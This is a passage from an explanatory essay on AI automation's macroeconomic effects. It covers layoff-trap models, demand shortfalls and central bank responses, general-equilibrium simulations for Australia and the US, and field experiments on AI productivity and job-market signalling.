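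A third assumption is that owners spend none of their profits on the product. In the example, an automated task removes 0.35 of workers' spending and, before integration costs, adds 0.70 to profit. If owners spent half of that gain, they would replace all the lost spending. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, gives a standard estimate that each extra dollar of share wealth raises consumption by about two cents. If investors value a lasting profit at 25 times its annual amount, an extra $1 of profit a year adds $25 to their wealth and 50 cents to their annual spending. The calculation is rough, and some shareholders live abroad, but it suggests that zero is much too low an estimate of owners' spending.

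Owners' spending has less effect on how much firms automate. With seven firms and owners who spend half their profits, the automated share falls only from 65% to 61%, because each firm's rivals still bear most of the spending lost to its layoffs. The joint optimum stays at 35%.

The assumption that workers spend half their income on a single industry's product may matter more than any of these. Workers spend far less than that on a product such as contract reviews. If the figure were 1%, ℓ would be 0.007 and the gap would be less than one percentage point. The argument therefore works only if the "industry" is most of the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others, but if the model describes the whole economy, it is hard to see why owners would spend nothing. Firms' payments for AI and its integration also drop out of the model,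 although in a whole economy they are income for chip makers, builders and consultants.

Easier integration can close the gap between how much firms automate under competition and how much would be best for them jointly. With the example's other numbers unchanged, full automation is both the competitive result and the joint optimum once *k* falls to 0.35 or less. Firms harm themselves by automating everything only when a layoff destroys more spending than it saves in costs. More productive AI widens the gap in the model, because each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals and their gains cancel out. But the model measures income in money, so it leaves out the benefit to buyers from lower prices.

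Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs have not reached the scale their model requires, and they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a current crisis. They suggest watching for falling profits during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain without lost demand because cheaper production normally raises profits.

### Lower prices, profits and investment

Even in the basic layoff model, output does not fall, so the result is not a recession in the usual sense. Firms produce the same amount however many tasks they automate, and weaker spending lowers the price instead. If firms broke even at a price of 1 before AI arrived, the price falls to about 0.76 when there are very many firms. Workers who keep their jobs at the old wage can then buy a third more of the product, but displaced workers lose so much that workers as a group can afford only about two-thirds as much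 as before.

Two days after Citrini's essay, the large trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply by Frank Flight. Flight argues that when AI lowers costs, either prices fall and people can afford more, or profits rise and owners spend them, invest them or pay them in tax. Paul Krugman similarly argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that people whose industries AI does not disrupt can spend more because falling prices raise their real incomes. He knows of no case in which technological disruption caused an economic crisis in the way Citrini describes, and notes that the 1990s technology boom led to a recession only when it ended.

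Falling prices help less when people have debts. If a displaced worker's salary halves, the mortgage payment stays the same even if software and legal advice get cheaper. Prices also fall less if firms keep part of the savings.

Flight also relies on the accounting identity that everything the economy produces and sells is someone's spending, whether on consumption, investment, government purchases or net exports. This is a good answer to Citrini's "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But the identity does not rule out a recession, because output and spending can fall together. In Citrini's scenario, real GDP is shrinking by the middle of 2027.

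Investment could replace lost consumption for a while. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP, and found that data-centre construction was increasing employment in the building industry. Flight adds that rapid automation would increase demand for computing power and raise its price until people became cheaper for some tasks. In Citrini's example, though, an AI agent that costs $200 a month replaces a manager on $180,000 a year, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match the manager's salary. Rising computing costs could slow the automation of low-paid or computing-intensive work long before they protected a manager like this one.

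People on both sides of this exchange trade in the markets they write about. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, says his investment portfolio has gained more than 200% since May 2023. His co-author Alap Shah is an investor and a former analyst at Citadel, a hedge fund that shares a founder with Citadel Securities, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Citadel Securities makes its money by buying and selling shares and other assets for clients, and its reply carries a notice that it is not investment research. These interests are a reason to rely on the arguments that readers can check, though they do not show that either argument is wrong.

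The "Engels' pause", a period in late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain when output per person rose while wages stagnated, partly supports Citrini. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it in the debate. It is a precedent for workers missing out on the gains from new technology for decades, but output kept growing, so it is a poor precedent for a collapse in total spending.

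### What central banks and governments can do

Flight thinks that a lasting fall in demand would require several unlikely conditions, including AI replacing nearly all labour. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, show that a much smaller change could be enough if policymakers did nothing. In their model, workers spend everything they earn and owners save much of their income. Employers are slow to change money wages, so a fall in spending can cause unemployment.

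Suppose output is $100, of which workers receive $60 and owners $40. AI then raises the owners' share from 40% to 43%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners' consumption and investment together stay at $40. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so output must fall until $40 is 43% of the total. That happens at about $93, a 7% drop, even though the economy could produce more than before.

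If the central bank instead cuts or raises interest rates as needed to maintain full employment, output eventually rises by 10% in the same example. Workers' total income rises by about 4.5%, compared with a fall of about 12% if the bank does not react. In the model, the same technology can therefore produce a boom or a slump, depending on how the central bank responds. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers "highly speculative" and do not predict a slump.

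Keeping everyone employed may be difficult at first, because when machines take over tasks, firms will keep all their workers only if real wages fall for a time. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise for real wages to fall. The central bank may therefore have to choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment, even while productivity grows quickly.

A different problem could arise once the investment boom fades, because weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, ordinary rate cuts can no longer restore demand, which economists call a liquidity trap. In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen argues that this is unlikely because it requires very poor opportunities for both investment and consumption. He also expects falling prices to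 support spending by making people's existing wealth worth more. His argument is strongest while firms are still building data centres, when Fornaro and Wolf also expect high investment to push up interest rates. Cowen disagrees with them more about what happens afterwards.

Governments can support demand directly. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which lower the cost of keeping workers and raise workers' incomes. That limits inflation and the loss of spending. A universal basic income does nothing to slow automation in the layoff-trap model, but it would replace some of the lost spending and could help end a slump. Smith argues in Noahpinion that if AI did crash the economy, policymakers would know how to respond. Citrini Research is more doubtful that they would act in time, because tax revenue depends heavily on wages and would fall just as more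 people needed help. Its scenario is therefore more plausible as a result of slow or divided government than as an unavoidable result of automation.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Automation can be too fast even if total spending never falls. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, study workers who need time to move into other jobs and can borrow only a limited amount in the meantime. As in Ide's model of training, the problem arises because people cannot borrow freely against their future earnings.

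Suppose a contract reviewer loses an $80,000 job, earns $30,000 a year while retraining for two years, and then earns $80,000 again. The reviewer could spread the loss over a whole career with a loan, but otherwise has to cut spending sharply for those two years. An extra dollar during that time is then worth much more to the reviewer than an extra dollar later. The firm ignores this when it decides how quickly to automate. Delaying some layoffs would reduce the firm's savings from automation but protect workers' incomes when they most need the money.

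Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation for this reason even if it does not want to redistribute income. When they fit their model to data, the best policy raises welfare by 4%. The case for slowing automation is temporary, because later generations can train for occupations that are less at risk.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, a single firm can automate too quickly, and the harm falls on its former workers. In the layoff trap, firms instead reduce their rivals' sales, so the problem disappears under a monopoly but would remain even if everyone could borrow freely. Better access to credit would reduce the harm in Beraja and Zorzi's model, as would unemployment benefits, but they find that slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous.

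## Simulations of the whole economy

AI could lead to layoffs that weaken spending, but prices, investment and hiring would also change at the same time. To work out the combined result, economists build a numerical model of a whole economy, solve it with and without AI, and compare the two solutions. In recent simulations, AI raises GDP by between less than 2% and more than 40%. Most of that range comes from differing assumptions about tasks, while the results for wages and unemployment depend much more on indirect effects.

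### From an input-output table to a working model

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. Economists use it to trace an order through the economy. Suppose every $100 of legal work uses $20 of software, and every $100 of software uses $10 of legal work. If households buy an extra $100 of legal work, law firms need $20 more software. Software firms then need $2 more legal work, for which law firms need another $0.40 of software, and so on. The rounds add up to about $102.04 of legal work and $20.41 of software. A single formula gives the same answer for any number of industries:

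*y* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ *f*.

Here *f* lists what final buyers purchase, *A* lists what each industry buys from the others per dollar of output, *I* is the identity matrix, and *y* is the output of each industry.

The calculation holds prices and production methods fixed. If AI halves the labour needed for a contract review, the analyst can enter the new figure, and half the reviewers become unnecessary. But in the calculation, the price of a review stays the same, clients order no more reviews, and nobody hires the reviewers who leave.

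A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model usually starts from the same table and adds these responses. The modeller writes equations for how firms choose their inputs, how households spend their income, and how prices move until supply equals demand in every market. To calibrate the model, the modeller sets its constants so that it reproduces the purchases, wages and employment of a base year. One year's data cannot show how strongly people respond to prices, so these elasticities have to come from other research or judgement. The modeller also decides which quantities to hold fixed, such as the number of people in work, which economists call choosing the closure. The modeller then changes something, such as the labour a task requires, and uses a computer to find the new prices at which every market clears.

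In a simple example, 20 of 100 equally paid workers do legal work and 80 do everything else, so people spend 20% of their income on legal work. AI then halves the labour needed for legal work, and competition halves its price relative to wages.

| Method | Legal workers | Other workers | Legal output | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output, purchases unchanged | 10 | 80 | unchanged | unchanged |
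| CGE, elasticity of substitution 0.5 | 15 | 85 | 50% more | 13% higher |
| CGE, elasticity of substitution 1 | 20 | 80 | 100% more | 15% higher |
| CGE, elasticity of substitution 2 | 33 | 67 | 233% more | 20% higher |

In the first row, ten people have no work. In the other rows, everyone has a job because the closure fixes employment at 100. A model with this closure cannot produce unemployment, no matter how disruptive the technology is.

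Real CGE models have too many equations to solve by hand. Lennox and Dixon use software that splits a large change into small steps, treats the equations as linear within each step, and updates the spending shares before the next. This largely avoids the error in Hulten's rule when savings are large.

### Generative AI in the Australian economy

Lennox and Dixon model 45 industries and 97 occupations in Australia. They took the country's input-output data for 2019, projected the economy to 2050 without generative AI, and then added the technology. For each task, a firm can use a worker alone, a worker with AI, or equipment that runs AI without a worker, and it picks the cheapest. The model therefore determines how much automation occurs, and automation rises when wages rise relative to the price of equipment. The model also includes the cost of AI, which covers electricity, telecommunications,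 computer services and hardware. Imports make up more than half of this cost.

Lennox and Dixon treat the economy as fully adjusted after about two decades. By then, workers do 46.7% of their original tasks with AI and 44.2% without it, and firms have automated the other 9.1%. GDP is 29.8% higher than it would have been. About a third of the gain, 10.1 percentage points, comes directly from higher productivity on tasks. The rest comes from added capital, partly because firms buy equipment to automate tasks and partly because activity moves towards industries that use a lot of capital.

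Household consumption rises by only 16.2%, because investment grows from 34.5% to 40.7% of GDP to keep replacing a larger stock of equipment. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 52.4%. Real wages rise in almost every occupation, although they fall slightly for keyboard operators, and pay differences between occupations widen only a little. Lennox and Dixon conclude that the shift of income towards owners of capital may matter more for inequality than the changes in relative wages.

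Their breakdown of employment shows how much a task count can differ from the final result. The first column gives how many more or fewer workers industries would need if their output stayed the same. The second gives the effect of changes in output.

| Occupation group | At unchanged output (thousands) | From changes in output (thousands) | Net change (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | −949 | +992 | +42 |
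| Professionals | −1,792 | +1,713 | −78 |
| Technicians and trades | −513 | +638 | +124 |
| Community and personal services | −228 | +224 | −4 |
| Clerical and administrative | −629 | +441 | −187 |
| Sales | −177 | +154 | −23 |
| Machine operators and drivers | −259 | +334 | +75 |
| Labourers | −133 | +185 | +52 |
| All workers | −4,684 | +4,684 | 0 |

Industries would need 1.8 million fewer professionals to produce the same output, but growth would restore all but 78,000 of those jobs. Clerical workers fare worse because AI can automate more of their work. In individual occupations, employment changes range from a 22% fall in lower-skilled office work to a 13% rise in manual work.

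The zero in the bottom row is an assumption. The model fixes the supply of labour at 17.3 million people and has no unemployment, so growth has to create exactly as many jobs as AI removes. The simulation can predict where people work after everyone has found a job, but it leaves out how long the search takes and how many people give up.

The pattern across industries also depends partly on an assumption about trade. Lennox and Dixon raise foreign demand for Australian exports by 10%, reasoning that other countries will use AI too, and this helps mining grow. AI saves labour in schools and health care, but demand for them grows slowly, so some of their workers move to industries that AI improves less. This shift, known as the Baumol effect, is modest in the simulation.

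The GDP result is most sensitive to how unevenly AI's benefits fall across tasks. Lennox and Dixon use exposure scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, to set the share of tasks on which AI could raise productivity. The scores do not measure the size of the gains, so Lennox and Dixon assume a statistical distribution with a tail of tasks on which AI helps enormously, and they vary how fat the tail is.

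The average score for augmentation is 64%. At that score, ignoring the cost of AI and the option to automate, the formula implies that AI at least doubles a worker's productivity on about 12% of tasks if the tail is fat, 3% in the main case, and less than 1% if the tail is thin. The thickness of the tail, which an exposure score doesn't measure, has the largest effect on the simulated gain in GDP. Moving from the thin tail to the fat one more than doubles the gain, while raising the main elasticities of substitution from 0.25 to 0.75 changes it by only 2.6 percentage points. Across nine variants, the gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%.

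Lennox and Dixon did not vary another important assumption, that savers will provide all the capital firms want at an unchanged rate of return. They acknowledge that global saving may not rise enough, in which case capital would cost more and firms would install less of it. They also leave out new tasks and any effect of AI on the pace of invention, both of which could make the gain larger.

### Three scenarios for the United States

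Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, simulate the years to 2030 and allow for unemployment. Their model is simpler than the Australian one in most other ways, with no separate industries and only two groups of workers. The cognitive group, 62% of US workers, covers management, professional, sales and office jobs. AI does not directly affect the tasks of the other group, which includes builders, drivers and cooks.

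The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic employs the economists who wrote it. The company has a stake in how people see AI's economic effects, but it is hard to say which result would suit it best, because a forecast of rapid growth may attract investors and one of mass unemployment may attract regulators. The equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change the main assumptions in an online version.

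Each scenario is a set of assumptions about tasks, from which the model calculates economic results. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of labour tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people or firms do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
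| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
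| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The calculation begins much like Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of labour tasks and handles 40% of that work, with a gain of 0.45 in logarithms. Labour receives 60% of income, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3%. GDP rises further because AI makes capital more profitable and firms add more of it. The assumed increase in the capital stock is 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. In the modest scenario, productivity rises by 0.7%, close to Acemoglu's forecast.

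All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work. The scenarios differ little until after 2027, so weak effects in the data so far do not rule out the extreme case.

### How displaced workers look for jobs

As AI takes over tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Demand for other workers rises, because people buy more buildings and deliveries, as well as more reports, as the economy grows richer. Two frictions slow workers' move from cognitive work to other work.

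The first obstacle is that wages fall slowly. If cognitive wages fell far enough immediately, firms would keep almost everyone. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close only half of the gap to that level each year, and that employers lay off workers they do not want to employ at the current wage. Laid-off workers can look for jobs in both groups, but their search is much less effective outside their old group. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job changes group, which implies that search across groups is 17% as effective as search within one. This falls to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, 100 unemployed office workers compete for jobs in the other group as if there were only four, so many stay unemployed while employers there struggle to hire.

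That shortage explains why other wages rise by 34% while cognitive wages fall by 11.5%. Workers' total income barely changes, because their share of GDP falls from 60% to 45.2% while GDP grows by 32%. Nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off.

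How quickly wages can fall determines whether cognitive workers bear the loss mainly through lower pay or unemployment. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, their wages fall by 42% and their unemployment rate is 2.6%. With very rigid pay, their wages end 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of them are unemployed. GDP differs much less, at 37% above the no-AI path with flexible pay and 29% above it with rigid pay.

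The model's assumptions, however, determine the direction of the employment change. Cognitive employment has to fall because the elasticity of substitution is only 0.5 and new tasks never outnumber automated ones. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the scenarios, reports that some outside economists questioned whether exposed occupations will shrink at all. Their doubt seems reasonable, since demand for cloth and steel once rose strongly when prices fell.

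The two groups are also very broad. The cognitive group includes teachers and most health professionals, so a programmer who retrains as a nurse stays in the same group, and everyone in a group earns the same wage. A displaced worker who changes groups immediately earns the new group's wage, with no penalty for inexperience. The model therefore probably understates individuals' losses from displacement.

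The model leaves out the layoff trap and any similar feedback from lost spending, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* also points out. This matters little when unemployment is 3.9%, but a 12% rate would severely test the ability of governments and central banks to maintain demand. The model also leaves out the extra demand from building data centres, which would counteract the lost spending while construction lasts.

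Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, because physical research tasks slow progress and discoveries take years to accumulate. But in the model, better research improves AI only through productivity gains that the modellers enter by hand, and Korinek and colleagues consider the result a likely lower bound.

### What the public expects

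Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to find out which scenario matches public opinion. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation.

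About a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product. 52% expected it to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 40% thought it would never make a Nobel-level discovery independently. When the researchers entered each person's answers into the model, the median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% and an unemployment rate of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

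Those figures come from a model that links the survey answers to the economy. Nobody in the survey predicted GDP or unemployment. Only 3,259 people gave a full set of usable answers, partly because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 instead of 2030.

The result also depends on how the researchers convert eight tasks into a share of all work. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight by 2030, which the researchers convert to 71% of cognitive work. But when they asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27% of their working hours. Using that figure would cut the affected share of all tasks in the economy from 44% to about 17%, below the modest scenario. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI can do, or the eight tasks may be a poor sample of that work.

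### When investment determines automation

Both of these simulations take AI's abilities as given. *GATE* (2025), a growth model by Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI, instead makes them depend on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power lets AI perform more tasks and run more copies of itself, which raises output, and part of that output pays for further investment. Growth can therefore speed up as automation spreads.

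In *GATE*, tasks that still need people limit output, as in the weak-links models. How much they limit it depends on whether displaced workers can move to those tasks, and the model allows only two extremes, in which they either move freely or never work again. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do half of them in unlimited amounts. Effective labour doubles if the displaced workers cannot move and quadruples if they can, because each remaining task then has twice as many people.

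*GATE* has no wage bargaining or job search, because an imaginary planner chooses investment and assigns workers to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. It is meant as an interactive tool for comparing assumptions. These include the amount of computing power needed to automate all work and the premise that full automation is eventually possible. The model can estimate how quickly investment would bring full automation closer, but it provides no evidence about how far away full automation is.

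### What drives the spread of results

The three models take different parts of the problem as given.

| Model | Main assumptions | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Lennox and Dixon | How AI's gains vary across tasks, total employment, the return on capital | Which tasks firms automate, and output, jobs and wages by industry or occupation |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI's reach, adoption, gain per task, share automated, new tasks | GDP, capital, wages for two groups, unemployment |
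| *GATE* | Computing power needed for automation, whether workers can move | Investment, the pace of automation, output |

The task-level inputs explain most of the spread in GDP gains across Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Multiplying AI's reach by adoption and by the logarithmic gain per task gives 0.012 in the modest scenario and 0.24 in the extreme one. This product is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario, and the GDP gain is too. The added capital magnifies the effect by a similar amount in each scenario, so GDP rises 2.3 to 2.7 times as much as productivity.

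The supply of capital still matters. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 21% if investment responds weakly to higher returns, and by 43% if savers provide unlimited capital at the usual return. This twofold difference is much smaller than the 20-fold difference between scenarios. Lennox and Dixon assume unlimited capital at the usual return, which helps explain why capital accounts for two-thirds of their gain.

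Pay is far more sensitive to the same assumption. The average wage falls 9% in one of those two cases and rises 30% in the other. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it and take a larger share of the gain from AI.

A GDP forecast is a poor guide to how workers will fare. GDP is about 30% higher in both the Australian simulation and the extreme American scenario. In the Australian simulation, nearly every occupation earns more and unemployment is impossible by assumption, whereas in the American scenario almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Some of the difference arises because firms automate 9% of labour tasks in Australia and 27% in America. The rest comes from how much time workers have to adjust, how easily they can change occupation, and how readily savers supply capital.

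In a further test, Korinek and colleagues keep AI's reach, adoption and gain per task at their substantial values but assume that 90% of AI use replaces workers, no new tasks appear, changing occupation is very hard, and capital is scarce. GDP still rises by 7.2%, not far below the original 8.3%, but workers' total income now falls. Restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take 84% of the GDP gain.

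These comparisons probably understate the importance of indirect effects, because they cover only the channels that the modellers included. The inputs also contain assumptions about some indirect effects. Korinek and colleagues choose the level of adoption, but in practice it depends on prices, wages and how quickly firms reorganise. If layoffs weakened spending, for example, firms might postpone the investment that adoption requires. A modeller who enters 60% adoption by 2030 has already assumed how those responses will turn out.

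## Experiments on tasks, and whether the gains reach output and prices

The simulations depend heavily on the productivity gain per task, which is best estimated from experiments. Most experiments measure only the first-order effect of that gain, on one task or in one workplace. A few newer studies also measure its effects on competing workers, finished products and company accounts. In software, where the evidence is best, much of the gain is lost before the product reaches its users.

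### What a workplace trial holds fixed

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets an AI tool, then compare the two groups. Suppose the law firm gives its new system to 50 randomly chosen reviewers out of 100. If those 50 average 30 minutes per contract and the other 50 average 60, the system is almost certainly the cause, because only chance decided who got it.

This result does not measure the effect on fees, salaries or hiring. Fifty lawyers are too few to change the market price of a contract review, and rival firms carry on as before. Even if a trial were big enough to push down fees, comparing the two groups would not reveal the fall, because both would face it. This is known as the missing intercept problem.

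The first studies of generative AI at work used short, well-defined tasks. Two of them, Noy and Zhang's on professional writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's on customer support, are the basis for Acemoglu's 27% saving. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also improved the quality of the writing by 18%. In the call centre, novices and lower-skilled agents gained most, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and skill formation. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction, so they had probably learned something from it. However, on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the model were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer.

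### Trials with newer tools

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran its first trial of coding tools in early 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects that they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. Such trials have become harder to run because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

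METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten people who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gain was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. Others declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The results suggest the slowdown of early 2025 had ended, but they don't reliably show the size of the later gain.

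Researchers can also randomise whole firms, which lets them observe some indirect effects. The startup experiment mentioned earlier, *Mapping AI into Production*, covered 515 fast-growing firms. Those that learned how others had reorganised around AI found 44% more uses for it, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the control group. Their demand for labour did not change, and their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower.

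Here the commercial gain was much larger than the gain in completed tasks, a difference that a task count would have missed. But the biggest increases in revenue were among the top tenth of firms, so the average does not describe a typical startup well. The comparison also leaves out rivals, which may have cut jobs if the startups took their customers.

### Measuring gains that come at others' expense

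Suppose 100 freelance translators compete for 20 jobs, so each has a 20% chance of getting one. Researchers give AI to half of them. The 50 with AI win 14 jobs (28%), and the 50 without it win 6 (12%). In an ordinary trial, the researchers would report that AI raises the chance of finding work by 16 percentage points. But if all 100 translators had AI, they would still be competing for 20 jobs, and each would again have a 20% chance.

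To detect this, researchers can vary the share of people who get help in each market, then compare people without help in markets where many rivals have it with similar people in markets where nobody does. In the example, the first group has a 12% chance and the second 20%. The ordinary comparison counts this loss of 8 percentage points as part of the gain.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to study job counselling for unemployed French graduates. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) to be offered intensive counselling, then chose the individuals at random. After eight months, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without one in the same areas. But those without an offer were 2.1 points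 less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in areas with no programme, so the net gain for those with an offer was only 0.4 points.

According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised evaluations, even the advantage over neighbours had disappeared after 12 months. In the most competitive job markets, people who were not offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in areas with no programme.

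The evidence of displacement is weaker than those figures suggest. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and Crépon and colleagues call the results for the full sample "mixed". If counselled graduates were taking other people's jobs, the harm should have grown with the share of graduates offered counselling. The trial could not confirm that it did, perhaps because it was too small to detect the difference. But the losses were larger where eligible graduates competed mainly with one another and where jobs were scarce, as the theory predicts.

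Counselling also differs from AI because it helps people find existing jobs without making their work cheaper. AI could lower the price of a translation and bring in new clients, so some translators' gains need not come as much from other translators' losses. A trial would have to vary the share of translators with AI across cities and record prices and the total amount of work. METR's recruitment problems suggest that, at least in software, researchers would struggle to find markets where nobody uses AI.

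*How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) applied a related design to an AI system that recommends vacancies on Sweden's largest online job board. People who received its suggestions clicked on and applied for more of the recommended jobs. But more applications do not necessarily lead to more filled vacancies, particularly when AI also makes applications easy to write.

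### When applications cost almost nothing to write

A tailored job application used to show an employer that the applicant had made an effort. Economists call this a signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for some people than others. If good programmers can quickly explain how they would do a job and weak ones struggle to, a specific and relevant application suggests ability. It no longer does when AI can write one for anybody.

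Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online labour market where workers submit a short proposal and a price. Before large language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Most prices were between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals also predicted who would complete the job successfully. After the models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored proposals, which no longer predicted success.

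To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and then removed the written signal. In the model, employers then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Without informative proposals, workers compete mainly on price, and the more able ones tend to charge more.

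The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only about 1%, so losing the signal mostly changed who got the work. The simulation is an extreme case because it assumes that proposals become useless and that employers find no substitute, such as a short paid test or an interview. Existing information was a poor substitute, since characteristics such as a worker's rating on the site explained only about 3% of the differences in estimated ability.

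*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) describes a similar problem with job advertisements. In a randomised trial, employers offered AI-written first drafts spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires did not rise. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire, which roughly cancels the increase in posts.

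In the control group, a long post usually meant that the employer had spent time on it and was serious about hiring. AI made all the posts about the same length, so applicants could no longer use length to identify serious employers. They spent time applying to employers who only wanted to see who was available, and Wiles and Horton estimate that the applicants' losses were six times as large as the employers' time savings. The trial took place in mid-2023 with GPT-3.5. A newer model might write more specific posts, but they would still not show whether the employer intended to hire anyone. Wiles suggests charging a small fee for each AI draft to deter casual posts.

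Writing help does not always remove useful information. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, ran an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers. Writing assistance with their résumés raised their chance of being hired by 8%, and employers seemed no less satisfied. This may be because clearer writing makes a person's experience easier to judge, whereas a letter tailored to one job is useful mainly as evidence of effort. Like the ordinary comparison in France, the 8% measures an advantage over competitors without assistance, and some or all of that advantage could disappear once everyone has assistance.

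Cover letters are closer to the proposals on Freelancer.com. In two field experiments, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues found that language models improved weak applicants' letters most, but that the better letters did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

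### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

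Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with the output of colleagues in the same months whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its original level as their use grew. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the comparison cannot show what caused it. If the comparison is sound, AI therefore raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its original level.

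The company did not assign AI at random, and the estimate depends on the method. With two other standard methods, the average gain from adoption is only 14% to 18%, and one of those results is not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. However, more productive people may also choose to use AI more.

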